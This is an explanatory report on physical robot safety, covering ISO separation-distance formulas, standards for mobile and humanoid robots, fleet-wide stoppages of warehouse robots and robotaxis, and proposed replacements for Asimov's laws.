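The system may measure the person's speed continuously. If it doesn't, it uses a constant 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, so *S*ₕ is 1.6 times the sum of the reaction time and the stopping time.

Suppose a woman walks at that speed towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, and it travels 0.15 metres while braking.

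| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| *S*ᵣ | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| *S*ₛ | braking distance | 0.15 m |
| Total before *C*, *Z*d and *Z*ᵣ | | 0.89 m |

The woman's own walking accounts for more than 70% of the total. Better brakes therefore help mostly by giving her less time to walk.

If the robot instead depends on a camera elsewhere in the building, and the detection arrives over the network 0.4 seconds later, the person and the robot both keep moving during the delay. The gap between them therefore has to grow by (1.6 + 1) × 0.4 = 1.04 metres, to 1.93 metres. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses a version of the formula that also multiplies the time for sensing and computing by the sum of the two speeds.

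Engineers can also rearrange the formula to find how fast the robot may go at its current distance from a person. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual version, which in slightly different notation is

*v* = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*d* − *C*)) − *aT* − *v*ₕ.

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, *a* is the robot's braking rate, *T* is the reaction time and *d* is the current distance. *C* now covers all the allowances. With no allowances, the robot in the example may drive at 1 metre per second when it is 0.89 metres from the woman and at about half that speed when it is half a metre away. It must be stationary at 16 centimetres. With the extra 0.4 seconds of delay, it could drive at only 9 centimetres per second when 0.89 metres away.

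The constant of 1.6 metres per second doesn't cover running. If someone ran at the robot at 3 metres per second and it began to react when they were 0.89 metres away, it would still be moving at more than half a metre per second when they collided.

### Which standards apply

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its second part covers complete installations, and ISO (2025) revised it to include most of ISO/TS 15066. The separation formula is now in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to use this method under the standard must follow that annex. The force and pressure limits are in Annex M, which is only informative. But Hartmann and colleagues expect these limits to matter more than before, because the main text refers to them and requires installers to measure contact.

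The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only the whole application can be safe for working alongside people. ISO illustrates how the risk depends on the task with two loads, a box of paper tissues and a small hot metal bolt. An arm that would be harmless carrying the tissues could injure someone when carrying the bolt.

ISO 10218 also doesn't cover places open to the public or the hazards of robots moving around on mobile platforms. A robot driving down an aisle is more likely to come under ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), which covers driverless industrial trucks, including "autonomous mobile robots" and "bots". Its braking rule requires a truck to be able to stop within the range of its system for detecting people, according to a summary by ANSI, the American standards institute.

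For industrial mobile robots that don't count as trucks, ISO had only a working draft, ISO 26058-1, in June 2026. ISO 13482 covers service robots, such as those that work among the public. The published version dates from 2014, and its replacement was in the final approval phase in June 2026.

Humanoids fit none of these well. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, warned in a report on humanoid standards that most existing standards assume the robot is bolted down or stable when standing still. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing and can fall over if its power fails. The separation formula treats a stopped robot as safe, but a humanoid 1.7 metres tall could fall on someone standing well beyond the 0.89 metres in the example.

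BSI, the British standards body, found that the truck standard excludes industrial robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover their mobility, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. ISO is writing a new standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, and a committee was reviewing the draft in June 2026. *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (roughly, "Making humanoid safety standards"; ZDNet Korea, 2026) reports that Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, expects ISO to publish it around May 2028. Franklin noted that standards are not laws, although companies have little choice but to follow them once customers or regulators ask for certification.

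### Why an "all clear" from the network is not enough

A safety-rated sensor is one whose makers have analysed how it can fail and shown that dangerous failures are rare enough. If the sensor detects a fault in itself, it triggers a stop. Engineers grade the whole safety function, from sensor to brakes, by performance level or safety integrity level. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 generally required performance level d, and the 2025 edition lists a minimum level for each safety function.

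Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. That is a low rate for one robot, but a hundred robots running day and night accumulate 876,000 hours a year. If each robot only just met the requirement, each such safety function would fail dangerously almost once a year on average across the fleet. Such a failure removes the protection, but people get hurt only if they need it before someone repairs it.

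An ordinary network message can't meet this standard. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the delays in the separation formula must be validated, allowing for the slowest case and for hardware faults. The 20-millisecond average from Wagner and colleagues' simulation would not qualify. Without a known maximum delay, the formula can't give a safe distance, because nobody can calculate how far the woman might walk before the robot reacts.

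An outdated "all clear" is also more dangerous than an outdated warning. Half a second after a camera reports an empty aisle, someone may have walked 80 centimetres into it. With an outdated warning, the robot usually only slows down for a person who has left. An "all clear" may also be false from the start, as with the missed man beside the rack.

A robot can, however, rely on a safety-rated scanner that the building's owner has put at a corner and connected to the robots through a safety-rated network. Such a network typically numbers its messages and checks them for errors, and a robot stops if it doesn't receive the next message in time. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes requirements for safe communication. The longest permitted delay still has to go into the formula, and a delay of 0.4 seconds adds 1.04 metres to the required separation. Parma and colleagues report that systems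 with certified real-time tracking of people have started to reach the market, following a 2022 technical specification.

### One person among several robots

The separation formula is for one robot and one person. What follows applies it to a fleet, so the difficulties are inferences.

Suppose the woman is standing in a narrow aisle, and two of the robots from the example approach her from opposite ends. Each starts to react when it is 89 centimetres away, travels another 25 centimetres, and stops 64 centimetres from her. Both have followed the formula, but she is shut in between them. If each robot waits for her to move away, all three will stay where they are.

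When a person is between two robots in an aisle, one robot should back out, provided its own sensors show that the floor behind it is clear. A robot moving away from the person needs no braking distance on that person's side, and a fleet manager that knows both robots' positions can choose the one with room to move. Letting only one robot into any aisle with a person in it would be better still, but the fleet manager would then need data about people. ISO 10218-2 has a clause on preventing people from getting trapped inside a guarded area, but the standard doesn't cover mobile platforms.

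A second robot also affects the force limits. If a slow robot bumps into the woman, she can normally step back, but if another robot is right behind her, the same bump can clamp her between them. Robots should therefore switch to the stricter clamping limit when another machine is close to the person. They can get the other machine's position from the shared world model.

#### Swerving towards a person

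A robot can move closer to a person when it avoids another robot. Suppose a robot drives past a woman at 1 metre per second, half a metre to her side. If the software counts only the robot's speed towards her, which is zero, the formula requires a gap of just 16 centimetres. If the robot then swerves towards her at 45 degrees to avoid a second robot ahead, it approaches her at 0.7 metres per second. The formula now requires about 65 centimetres, so the half-metre gap is too small even though she hasn't moved.

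A cautious designer would calculate the gap from the robot's full speed in any direction, or forbid swerving near people and make the robot brake instead. The braking robot may get hit by the other robot, but that is the right result under Asimov's ranking, which puts people above the robot's own survival. Hobbs and Li describe a comparable order of requirements for a system that takes control of F-16 fighters to stop them from hitting the ground: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Although preventing the crash comes last, the system has saved 13 pilots by their count.

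Braking slows a robot's work, and Parma and colleagues measured by how much with a single robot arm. In 15,000 seconds of simulation, a conventional controller that could only slow down or stop on its path completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, while one that was free to dodge completed 994. But dodging took the arm far off its path, and the researchers warn that it could hit fixed equipment or confuse the person. They prefer a third controller, which adjusts the arm's speed and lets it leave the path only within narrow bounds. On average, this controller strayed from the path 63% less than the freely dodging one in simulation and about half as much on a real arm. When it finds no safe movement, it brakes as hard as it can.

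The comparison used recordings of human movement, so the person could not react to the arm. In a warehouse, someone who jumps away from one robot may land in front of another.

#### Mistaking robots for people

Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that most separation sensors can't tell people from machines. When a delivery robot passes a robot arm, the arm slows down as if a person had arrived, which could happen all day in a busy building.

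One proposal is for robots to keep a smaller distance from other machines than from people, because only money is at stake in a collision between machines. This requires telling people and machines apart. A pressure-sensitive floor can't do so by weight alone, because a loaded worker can put 60 kilograms on one foot and a light vehicle only 50 on one wheel. Thermal cameras did better and could detect a person up to 4 metres away, though clothing and helmets weaken the signal.

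Robots could also transmit their positions so that the arm's software ignores anything there. But it would then also ignore someone walking right beside the delivery robot. Mistaking a robot for a person wastes only a few seconds, but the opposite error leaves a person unprotected. The smaller distance is therefore justified only when the sensors have confirmed that no person is nearby.

#### Behind a corner

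A robot that treats messages only as advice has to slow down at every blind corner, to the speed given by the formula. If its own sensors cover half a metre beyond the corner, the robot in the example can take it at about half a metre per second. A slower robot covers less distance each second, and *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that the time a robot needs to stop also falls dramatically as its speed falls.

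If one robot warns another that a person is behind a corner, the approaching robot can wait further back or take another aisle. The person gets no warning unless the system also has a signal for people, such as a light or a sound. In Fortune (2019), an Amazon worker named Taillon describes hearing warehouse robots moving around her that she couldn't see, and wondering, "Where are they going to come from?" She found it nerve-racking at first.

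### Amazon's robotics vest

Taillon's job was to enter a fenced area where robots carry shelves and pick up fallen toys or clear traffic jams. She wore a light-up belt that made the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change route. At one Californian warehouse, 25 to 30 people per shift wear a vest that does the same, according to Amazon. Before walking onto the robots' floor, the wearer activates an "access path", and the robots slow down or plan their routes around it.

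An Amazon manager told TechCrunch that workers used to mark out the squares of floor where they would be, so that the traffic planner could route robots around them. This protected workers only while they stayed in those squares. A vest now sends a signal from wherever the worker is. This gives robots some of the information about people that they have about each other, but they still have no information about where the worker will go next.

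Amazon uses the vest's signal only to make the robots more cautious, and it works alongside their own obstacle detection. If someone forgets the vest or its battery dies, the fleet manager receives the same data as it would if the floor were empty. A fence reduces this risk, because the company controls who goes in and can check their vests at the gate.

The vest would protect people much less around robots that work in the open. In 2022, Amazon announced Proteus, which it described as its first fully autonomous mobile robot and which doesn't need a caged-off area (Mui, 2022, *The Amazon robots are here*). A visitor in its path may not be wearing anything that sends a signal, so Proteus has to detect people itself.

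### What injury figures would have to show

The published descriptions of the vest come mostly from Amazon and its employees, and they don't compare injuries before and after its introduction. A warehouse's total injury count would be a poor measure of the vest's effect, because it would include strains, falls and other injuries not caused by a robot hitting someone.

The number of collisions also depends on the size of the fleet. By the end of 2019, Amazon had more than 200,000 robotic vehicles, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Fortune. Collisions could have become more common over that year even if each robot had become safer.

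Judging a separation rule would require counting the collisions and near misses per thousand encounters between robots and people. Near misses are worth including because the rarer an accident is, the longer it takes to show that a safeguard prevents it.

According to a calculation Goodall cites, a driverless car would have to drive 725,000 miles without a crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it crashes less often than a human driver. To show the same for fatal crashes, it would have to drive 300 million miles without one.

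### Harms that physical limits miss

The separation formula can't detect some harms, such as strain from repetitive work. Robots that bring shelves to a worker spare her walking, but they can also make her repeat the same movement hundreds of times an hour, which can injure her shoulder even if every robot stays 2 metres away. A fleet can also frighten people without touching them. Himmelsbach and colleagues count threatening movements as a safety problem because they can cause psychological harm. The vest protects a worker by reporting her position, but it could also let her employer time her breaks.

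Robots that act as companions can cause harms that limits on force do not address. China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that would bar them from encouraging emotional dependence, require consent for collecting private data, and make them identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on (Global Times, *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, 2026).

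Physical limits can be defended on the grounds that they have a narrower purpose than preventing every kind of harm. A machine can use them to decide within a tenth of a second when to stop, based on things that it can measure and an inspector can check. A robot that had to avoid every kind of harm would need to estimate fright, boredom and loss of privacy before each movement, and might be unable to move at all, like Goodall's car, which could not leave the driveway.

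This is a good defence of the formula, but it doesn't justify an employer treating compliance as proof that the workplace is safe. Someone still has to set a humane pace of work and decide who may see the location data. Those decisions take days rather than milliseconds, so there is little reason to leave them to the robots.

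## Can a fleet cause harm when every robot follows its rules?

Most safety rules for robots include some version of "if in doubt, stop", which can cause trouble when many robots stop at once. The rule usually works well for a single robot. A stopped delivery robot, for example, takes up half a square metre of floor, and people walk round it.

Suppose each of 500 robots stands still 1% of the time. If they stop for unrelated reasons, about five are standing still at any moment, and the chance of finding 20 or more is less than one in a million. If they all stop for the same reason, such as a lost radio signal, all 500 stand still at once for about 14 minutes a day. Each robot's record is identical in both cases, so testing one robot would not reveal the difference. Robots that share a network, a fleet manager or the same software could stop together for many reasons.

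Asimov's laws miss harm that robots cause together because they apply to one robot at a time. Suppose two robots have stopped one behind the other in a narrow hospital corridor, and porters need to get a patient's bed through. Robot A has a consequence engine like the ones Winfield's group built, and the engine predicts that robot B will stay where it is. The bed is stuck in every simulation because B alone blocks it. The patient is equally badly off whatever A does, so A's rule lets it choose whatever is safest for itself, and it stays put. B's engine gets the same result, so B stays too. Neither robot is waiting for the other, so this isn't a deadlock. Both would be applying their rule correctly to accurate data. Winfield's group never tested such a case, so the outcome is an inference.

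Real fleets have failed in this way, although none of them runs on Asimov's laws. Most of the known cases involve driverless taxis, which exchange data with a central computer and can ask remote staff for help. The lessons from taxis may not apply to hospitals and warehouses, but one of the cases did happen in a warehouse.

### The fire at Ocado's warehouse

At warehouses run by Ocado, a British online supermarket, robots drive on top of a large grid and lift boxes of groceries from the stacks beneath it. On 16 July 2021, three of these robots collided in Erith, south-east London, and caused a fire. About 800 staff got out before the fire brigade arrived, according to the London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters, who needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. Nobody was hurt, and Ocado Group's *Statement regarding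 incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) put the damage at less than 1% of the grid.

In Ocado Group's *Earnings Call Transcript* from September 2021, chief executive Tim Steiner says Ocado's earlier tests had shown that its robots could cope with a type of collision that occasionally occurs. In Erith, however, the two robots that collided also hit a third. Steiner says the older robots could penetrate something in such a crash, but he doesn't specify what.

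The robots in Erith were not all following their rules. Steiner described the repairs as protection for the rare event that robots "didn't behave exactly as intended". Ocado did not explain the first collision, so outsiders can't tell whether the network or the traffic software contributed. The case is still relevant to groups of robots because testing had cleared a collision between two robots, but on the grid a third could be right beside them.

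Afterwards, Ocado ran the older robots more slowly and with slightly more space around them while its engineers prepared two small hardware changes. It expected to restore full capacity by the end of November. Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) estimates that the disruption reduced orders by about 300,000 in the first seven weeks.

### Cruise's cars in North Beach

On the night of 11 August 2023, about ten driverless taxis owned by Cruise stalled on two narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach district, as did several more a few miles away, near a music festival. Fortune (2023) reported that a police officer drove one car out of the way but couldn't get control of the others, and the street had to close.

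Cruise first blamed the festival crowd for overloading the mobile network. The police confirmed that the crowd had caused connection problems, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023). Five days after the jam, Cruise gave a different explanation, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). Cruise said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car in North Beach, and it stopped to wait for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars queued up behind it. Limited network bandwidth made the jam worse by delaying the advisers' instructions to several cars. The cars got moving again after about 15 minutes.

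Cruise gave both explanations, and the second was more convenient for a company that depended on its network. But even in that version, every car behaved reasonably, since a car should stop when someone is blocking it and the car behind should wait. With a slow connection, one pedestrian was enough to make cars following those two rules block the street.

Nobody appears to have been hurt, but Aaron Peskin, who represented North Beach on the city's Board of Supervisors, worried about what would have happened if emergency services had needed to get through (The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*). Cruise told KTVU that it had addressed the problems and that they didn't recur during the rest of the festival, but it didn't describe the fix. It also said its cars could drive without remote advisers and would try to pull off the road if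 they lost the network.

### Waymo's cars in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo, which runs the city's largest driverless taxi service, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a person a request to confirm that it should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer stood in the road.

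The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted more than 1,500 stalled cars. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian article that relays the magazine Fast Company's study of public records, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, which could include the same car stopping twice. A count of stops seems more plausible than a count of cars, since Waymo had only about 3,000 cars nationwide.

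At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Someone had to retrieve a car at least 63 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes an emergency dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

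The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo blamed the backlog. The cars' shared reliance on a limited pool of staff probably mattered more than their mobile connection, because it let a problem at some junctions delay cars at all the others.

Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo and asked it to "get the cars off the road immediately" (Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*). The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It later updated the software to give every car more information about regional power cuts, gave its hotline staff more training and began ranking problems by urgency. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

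### How a queue of requests builds up

Suppose a company has 500 cars and 25 operators, and each request takes 20 seconds to answer. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once an hour. That adds up to 10,000 seconds of work an hour, which three operators could handle, so 25 seems like more than enough.

Then the traffic signals fail, and all 500 cars ask at once. The operators can answer 25 cars every 20 seconds, so the last car gets its answer after

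(500 / 25) × 20 = 400 seconds,

or nearly seven minutes. The average is 210 seconds.

The queue may never clear if the cars keep meeting dark signals. Suppose each car drives for 240 seconds after getting an answer and then needs another. The operators can reach each car only once every 400 seconds, so it waits for the other 160. At any moment, about 200 of the 500 cars are standing at junctions.

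Cars also block one another. If six are in line on a narrow street, the last car can't leave until operators have answered all six. If the operators take requests in random order, that takes about 350 seconds on average. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and that clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. An operator who treats each car as a separate problem may spend 20 seconds helping one that is still blocked.

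KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for its fleet of about 3,000 cars. If 1,500 cars asked for help at once, and all 70 operators worked at the speed in the example, the last car would get its answer after just over seven minutes. The ambulance waited 40 minutes. Perhaps the real requests took longer, or the cars had blocked each other in, but Waymo hasn't released the figures needed to tell. Hiring more operators would shorten the wait, but answering all 500 cars in the example within 20 seconds would take 500 operators, as many people as it would take to drive the cars.

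### Stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, though everyone got out safely. Some halted in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Another passenger was stuck for more than 90 minutes among heavy lorries, according to Investor.bg's *Авария на роботаксита в Китай разкрива по-широките рискове от автономните коли*, a Bulgarian article based on a trade magazine.

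The Wuhan police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, and Baidu made no immediate comment, so it is unclear whether a central computer failed, whether the cars lost their connection, or what Baidu changed afterwards. The breakdowns presumably had a common cause, because a hundred cars would be very unlikely to fail independently on the same evening.

San Francisco had another, smaller case on 4 July 2026, when about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck after a fireworks display because crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures blocked their way. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some stood there until their batteries ran out and that tow trucks had to remove several. A remote operator can't move a car with a flat battery, so a car that waits long enough will stay in the way until it is towed.

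### The "mechanical conscience" framework

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a way to measure the harm that a group can cause while each member behaves well. Despite its name, their invention is a filter between a robot's ordinary controller and its motors. The designer expresses each rule as a number *φ*, which is zero or more when the robot complies and negative when it doesn't. The total cost of a robot's violations is

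*Ψ* = Σ *α*ᵢ max(0, −*φ*ᵢ),

where *α*ᵢ is the weight of rule *i*. A rule that the robot obeys adds nothing, and a broken rule adds more the worse the violation. The filter then picks the action *u* that minimizes

‖*u* − *û*‖² + *ηΨ*,

where *û* is the action that the ordinary controller proposed and *η* sets the strength of the correction. This is similar to the smallest safe correction in Wang and colleagues' controller, except that breaking a rule is expensive instead of forbidden.

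For a group, the framework adds up costs at three levels:

*Ψ*total = Σ *Ψ*ₖ + Σ *Ψ*ᵢⱼ + *Ψ*global.

The first sum covers each robot's own rules. The second covers rules for each pair of robots, such as a minimum distance, and the last term covers rules for the whole group. The total is zero only if the robots follow all of these rules. If every robot follows its own rules, the first sum is zero, but the total can still be positive.

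During the San Francisco power cut, seven Waymo cars blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo. Suppose a group rule allowed at most two stopped cars on one block, with *φ* equal to 2 minus the number of stopped cars. With seven cars, *φ* is −5 and the group term is positive, even if every car has followed its own rules. Batzorig and colleagues didn't test a rule like this. Their evidence comes from a simulation in which four agents cross a shared space to reach random destinations, with the comparison based on 200 runs.

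| Rules in the filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Individual | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Individual and pair | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Individual, pair and group | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Rules for individual robots made almost no difference to the number of near-collisions, while rules for pairs of robots removed most of them. The result is clear but unsurprising, because the pair rule penalizes exactly what the researchers counted, and collision-avoidance software has had rules for pairs for years.

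The group term is the new part and the one that matters for blocked roads, but the evidence for it is weak. It was meant to discourage deadlock, but the agents completed slightly fewer tasks with it than without it. It cut near-collisions by only 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance because the standard errors are reported only as below 1%.

Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the framework on physical robots or compared it with the best rival methods. They also leave open how robots should divide responsibility for harm they cause together. In the Alamo Square example, five of the seven cars have to leave, but the formula doesn't determine which five.

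The framework also adds a penalty when a robot can't confidently classify an action as acceptable, which might make mass stoppages worse. If, during a power cut, every car can confidently classify standing still as acceptable but not crossing a junction, every car's filter will favour standing still. The group term would have to be large enough to outweigh this penalty, and nobody has shown how to set it.

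### Is stopping still the best default?

There is a strong case for stopping, because a moving car with wrong information about the road can kill someone within a second, while a stopped car usually gives other people time to react. Stopping is especially valuable when a whole fleet has the same fault. If the cars in Wuhan had kept driving after their software failed, the result could have been far worse than a traffic jam. Waymo claims that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco, and stopping readily presumably helps.

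However, crash figures don't include harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed. In Futurism, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that robotaxis put burdens on other road users that human drivers don't. He accepts that the benefits may be greater, but wants people to count the burdens too. San Francisco's transport agency has needed about 20 minutes per call to resolve problems with stopped cars. A human driver whose car is blocking a fire engine can usually move it in a few seconds.

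A robot that stops in the middle lane of a ring road or in a fire exit can also put people in danger. Stopping still seems right as an immediate response, but a fleet also needs rules for where its robots may stop and what happens next.

### Staggering, limits and emergency priority

Staggering the requests would help even without extra staff. In the queue example, the cars could send their requests in groups of 25, with 20 seconds between groups. The operators would still need 400 seconds to answer them all, but cars whose turn hadn't come could wait at the kerb instead of in a junction. Waymo did something similar when it parked its cars and recalled them in waves, but only after they had blocked the streets.

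A better solution is for the cars to ask fewer questions. If 500 cars need to know whether the signals in one district are out, a single operator could answer for all of them in 20 seconds. Waymo's software update moves toward this approach, according to Smart Cities Dive. But a wrong answer would also reach all 500 cars, so each car would still have to check with its own sensors that the junction was clear.

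A limit on how many robots may stop in one place has to apply before they get there, because a robot that detects a person in front of it must stop, however many others have already stopped nearby. The fleet manager should therefore let a robot into a corridor only if people could still get out with every robot in it stopped. For example, if a corridor is 2.5 metres wide, each robot takes up 0.8 metres and people need 1.2 metres to get past, only one robot may stand at any point along it.

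In a warehouse that uses VDA 5050, a robot that loses its connection stops at the last point it was cleared to reach, so the fleet manager can make sure that point is never in front of an exit. The equivalent in a city is to keep most robotaxis away from places where they are likely to get stuck. San Francisco now uses virtual boundaries to keep them out of large events, according to GSMinfo. This makes it harder for people at the event to get a ride, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping the streets open.

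With priority for emergency services, a car that is blocking an ambulance would wait at most 20 seconds for a free operator instead of up to 380. But somebody first has to report which car it is, and the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold couldn't do that. A California law gave driverless-car companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments also want their "avoid the area" alerts to go straight into Waymo's software. At the March hearing, Waymo's representative couldn't commit to that.

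The city's deputy fire chief told the hearing that remote operators can't always move a car. Crews on the spot therefore need a way to move it themselves. Asimov's Second Law would let a firefighter order a robotaxi to back up, but it would also let the pedestrians in North Beach order one to stay where it was, since the law doesn't distinguish between people. Emergency crews would need a code or key that nobody else has and that works when the mobile network is down.

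## What principles have been proposed in place of Asimov's laws?

Asimov's laws bind robots, but most of the proposed replacements mainly bind the people who design, sell, own and run them. This should make it easier to hold someone responsible for an accident, although that is still hard when two robots with different owners cause the accident together.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot and a cleaning company's robot meet in a corridor where a visitor is standing near the wall. The robots send each other their positions and speeds, and each is supposed to make half the swerve needed to avoid a collision. The delivery robot starts to turn, but its message about this takes 0.4 seconds to arrive. By then the cleaning robot has calculated its share from an older message and swerved further than necessary, towards the visitor. He steps back into the path of the delivery robot, which knocks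 him over and breaks his wrist.

Neither robot planned the combined movement that hurt the visitor, and either would have passed him safely on its own. The delivery robot hit him only because the cleaning robot, responding correctly to the newest data it had, made him step back. He will want to know who is responsible, and the answer depends partly on what the robots recorded. The proposals for new principles do not discuss an accident like this, so applying the principles to it is an inference.

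### Murphy and Woods's laws

In 2009 Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, an expert on automation safety, published three laws modelled on Asimov's. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) gives the wording, which slightly shortened is:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics".
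2. A robot must respond to people "as appropriate for their roles".
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can transfer control smoothly and that this doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

Murphy had lost patience with engineers who treated Asimov's laws as a design goal. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of CRASAR, her rescue robotics centre, she recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people. The robot was avoiding sources of heat, and it avoided people because they are warm. She insisted on exactly three laws, in Asimov's pattern, to make a point, but she agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start afresh.

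Murphy and Woods's first law makes people responsible for safety. They argued that a court would treat a robot as a product and look for whoever made it, set it up or failed to supervise it. Designers also can't excuse themselves by calling a particular fault unpredictable. Nobody can predict when a robot will lose its radio signal or receive a message 0.4 seconds late, but both will happen sometimes, so the design has to allow for them. Murphy and Woods also wanted robots to carry recorders for accident investigations and ordinary debugging.

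The second proposed law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. This addresses a weakness in Asimov's second law, which gives a firefighter and a prankster equal authority over a robotaxi. Under the proposed law, a robot could obey the firefighter, ask a junior employee to get a superior's approval, and ignore a hacker.

Woods explained the proposed third law with the example of a robot at the edge of a drop. The robot should normally refuse to drive over, but if a person needs it to, it should transfer control to that person smoothly. This is much harder with a fleet, because many robots may need a person's help at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

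In the hospital corridor, the first law binds both the hospital and the cleaning company. It applies to a whole "human-robot work system", which could include both robots, the staff and perhaps the visitor. But nobody deployed that whole system, because each owner deployed only one robot, which may have passed every technical standard when tested alone. The three laws don't mention robots that act together, so it is unclear from them who had to test the two robots together.

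### The British principles

Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, set out five rules that they had drafted in 2010 at a meeting of engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists. People usually call them the EPSRC principles, after the British research council that helped to organise the meeting. In brief:

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
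2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should design them to be safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured objects, and their makers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

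The principles keep almost nothing of Asimov's Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself. Owners may protect a robot as they would a house or a car, but the drafters deleted a phrase that would have allowed makers to build in "self-defence", such as an electric shock for thieves.

The fifth principle is the most useful for the visitor. In Britain, anyone with a car has to register as its keeper, but there is no such register for dogs and cats. Boden and colleagues thought robots should be treated like cars. A searchable register would help an injured person start finding out who is responsible. It wouldn't fully settle liability, because a designer and a user might share the blame if a design flaw and the user's modifications together made a robot malfunction.

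The visitor could look up both robots and get two names. Two owners could presumably share liability, just as a designer and a user can. But he couldn't find out that a message had arrived late, because the principles don't require robots to keep a record of what they do. The principles also treat each robot as a separate product, so the register would list each robot but not the arrangement by which they coordinate a swerve, which is what failed. One possible remedy is to register such arrangements too, with the name of whoever approved them.

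### Names, labels and impersonation

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, Pasquale points out that Asimov's First Law doesn't settle whether losing a job counts as harm. Driverless cars, for example, might prevent thousands of deaths a year but also put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work. He proposes four laws for the people who build robots. Robots should help professionals instead of replacing them, should not pass for human, should not intensify arms races, and must always indicate who created, controls and owns them.

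The last of Pasquale's laws comes with a duty for the robot's creator. Because a robot may change through contact with people and other machines, the creator has to build in limits that record those influences and prevent bad results. Anyone who hacks or disables the limits becomes responsible for the robot's wrongdoing.

A message from another robot is an influence, so this law applies more directly to the corridor accident than anything in the two older lists. Pasquale seems to have had slower changes in mind, such as a robot picking up bad habits over months. If his law also covers single messages, the cleaning robot should have recorded the late message. The visitor would also learn more names, since creators and controllers have to identify themselves along with owners. But Pasquale doesn't explain how to divide the blame among them.

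In 2025 Dariusz Jemielniak, a professor at Kozminski University and an associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, proposed adding a fourth law to Asimov's three (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). It would forbid a robot or AI to deceive people by impersonating a human. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that this would require measures including compulsory disclosure when a person deals directly with an AI, labels on AI-generated content, and legislation to enforce both. He admits that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to detect or watermark AI-generated content.

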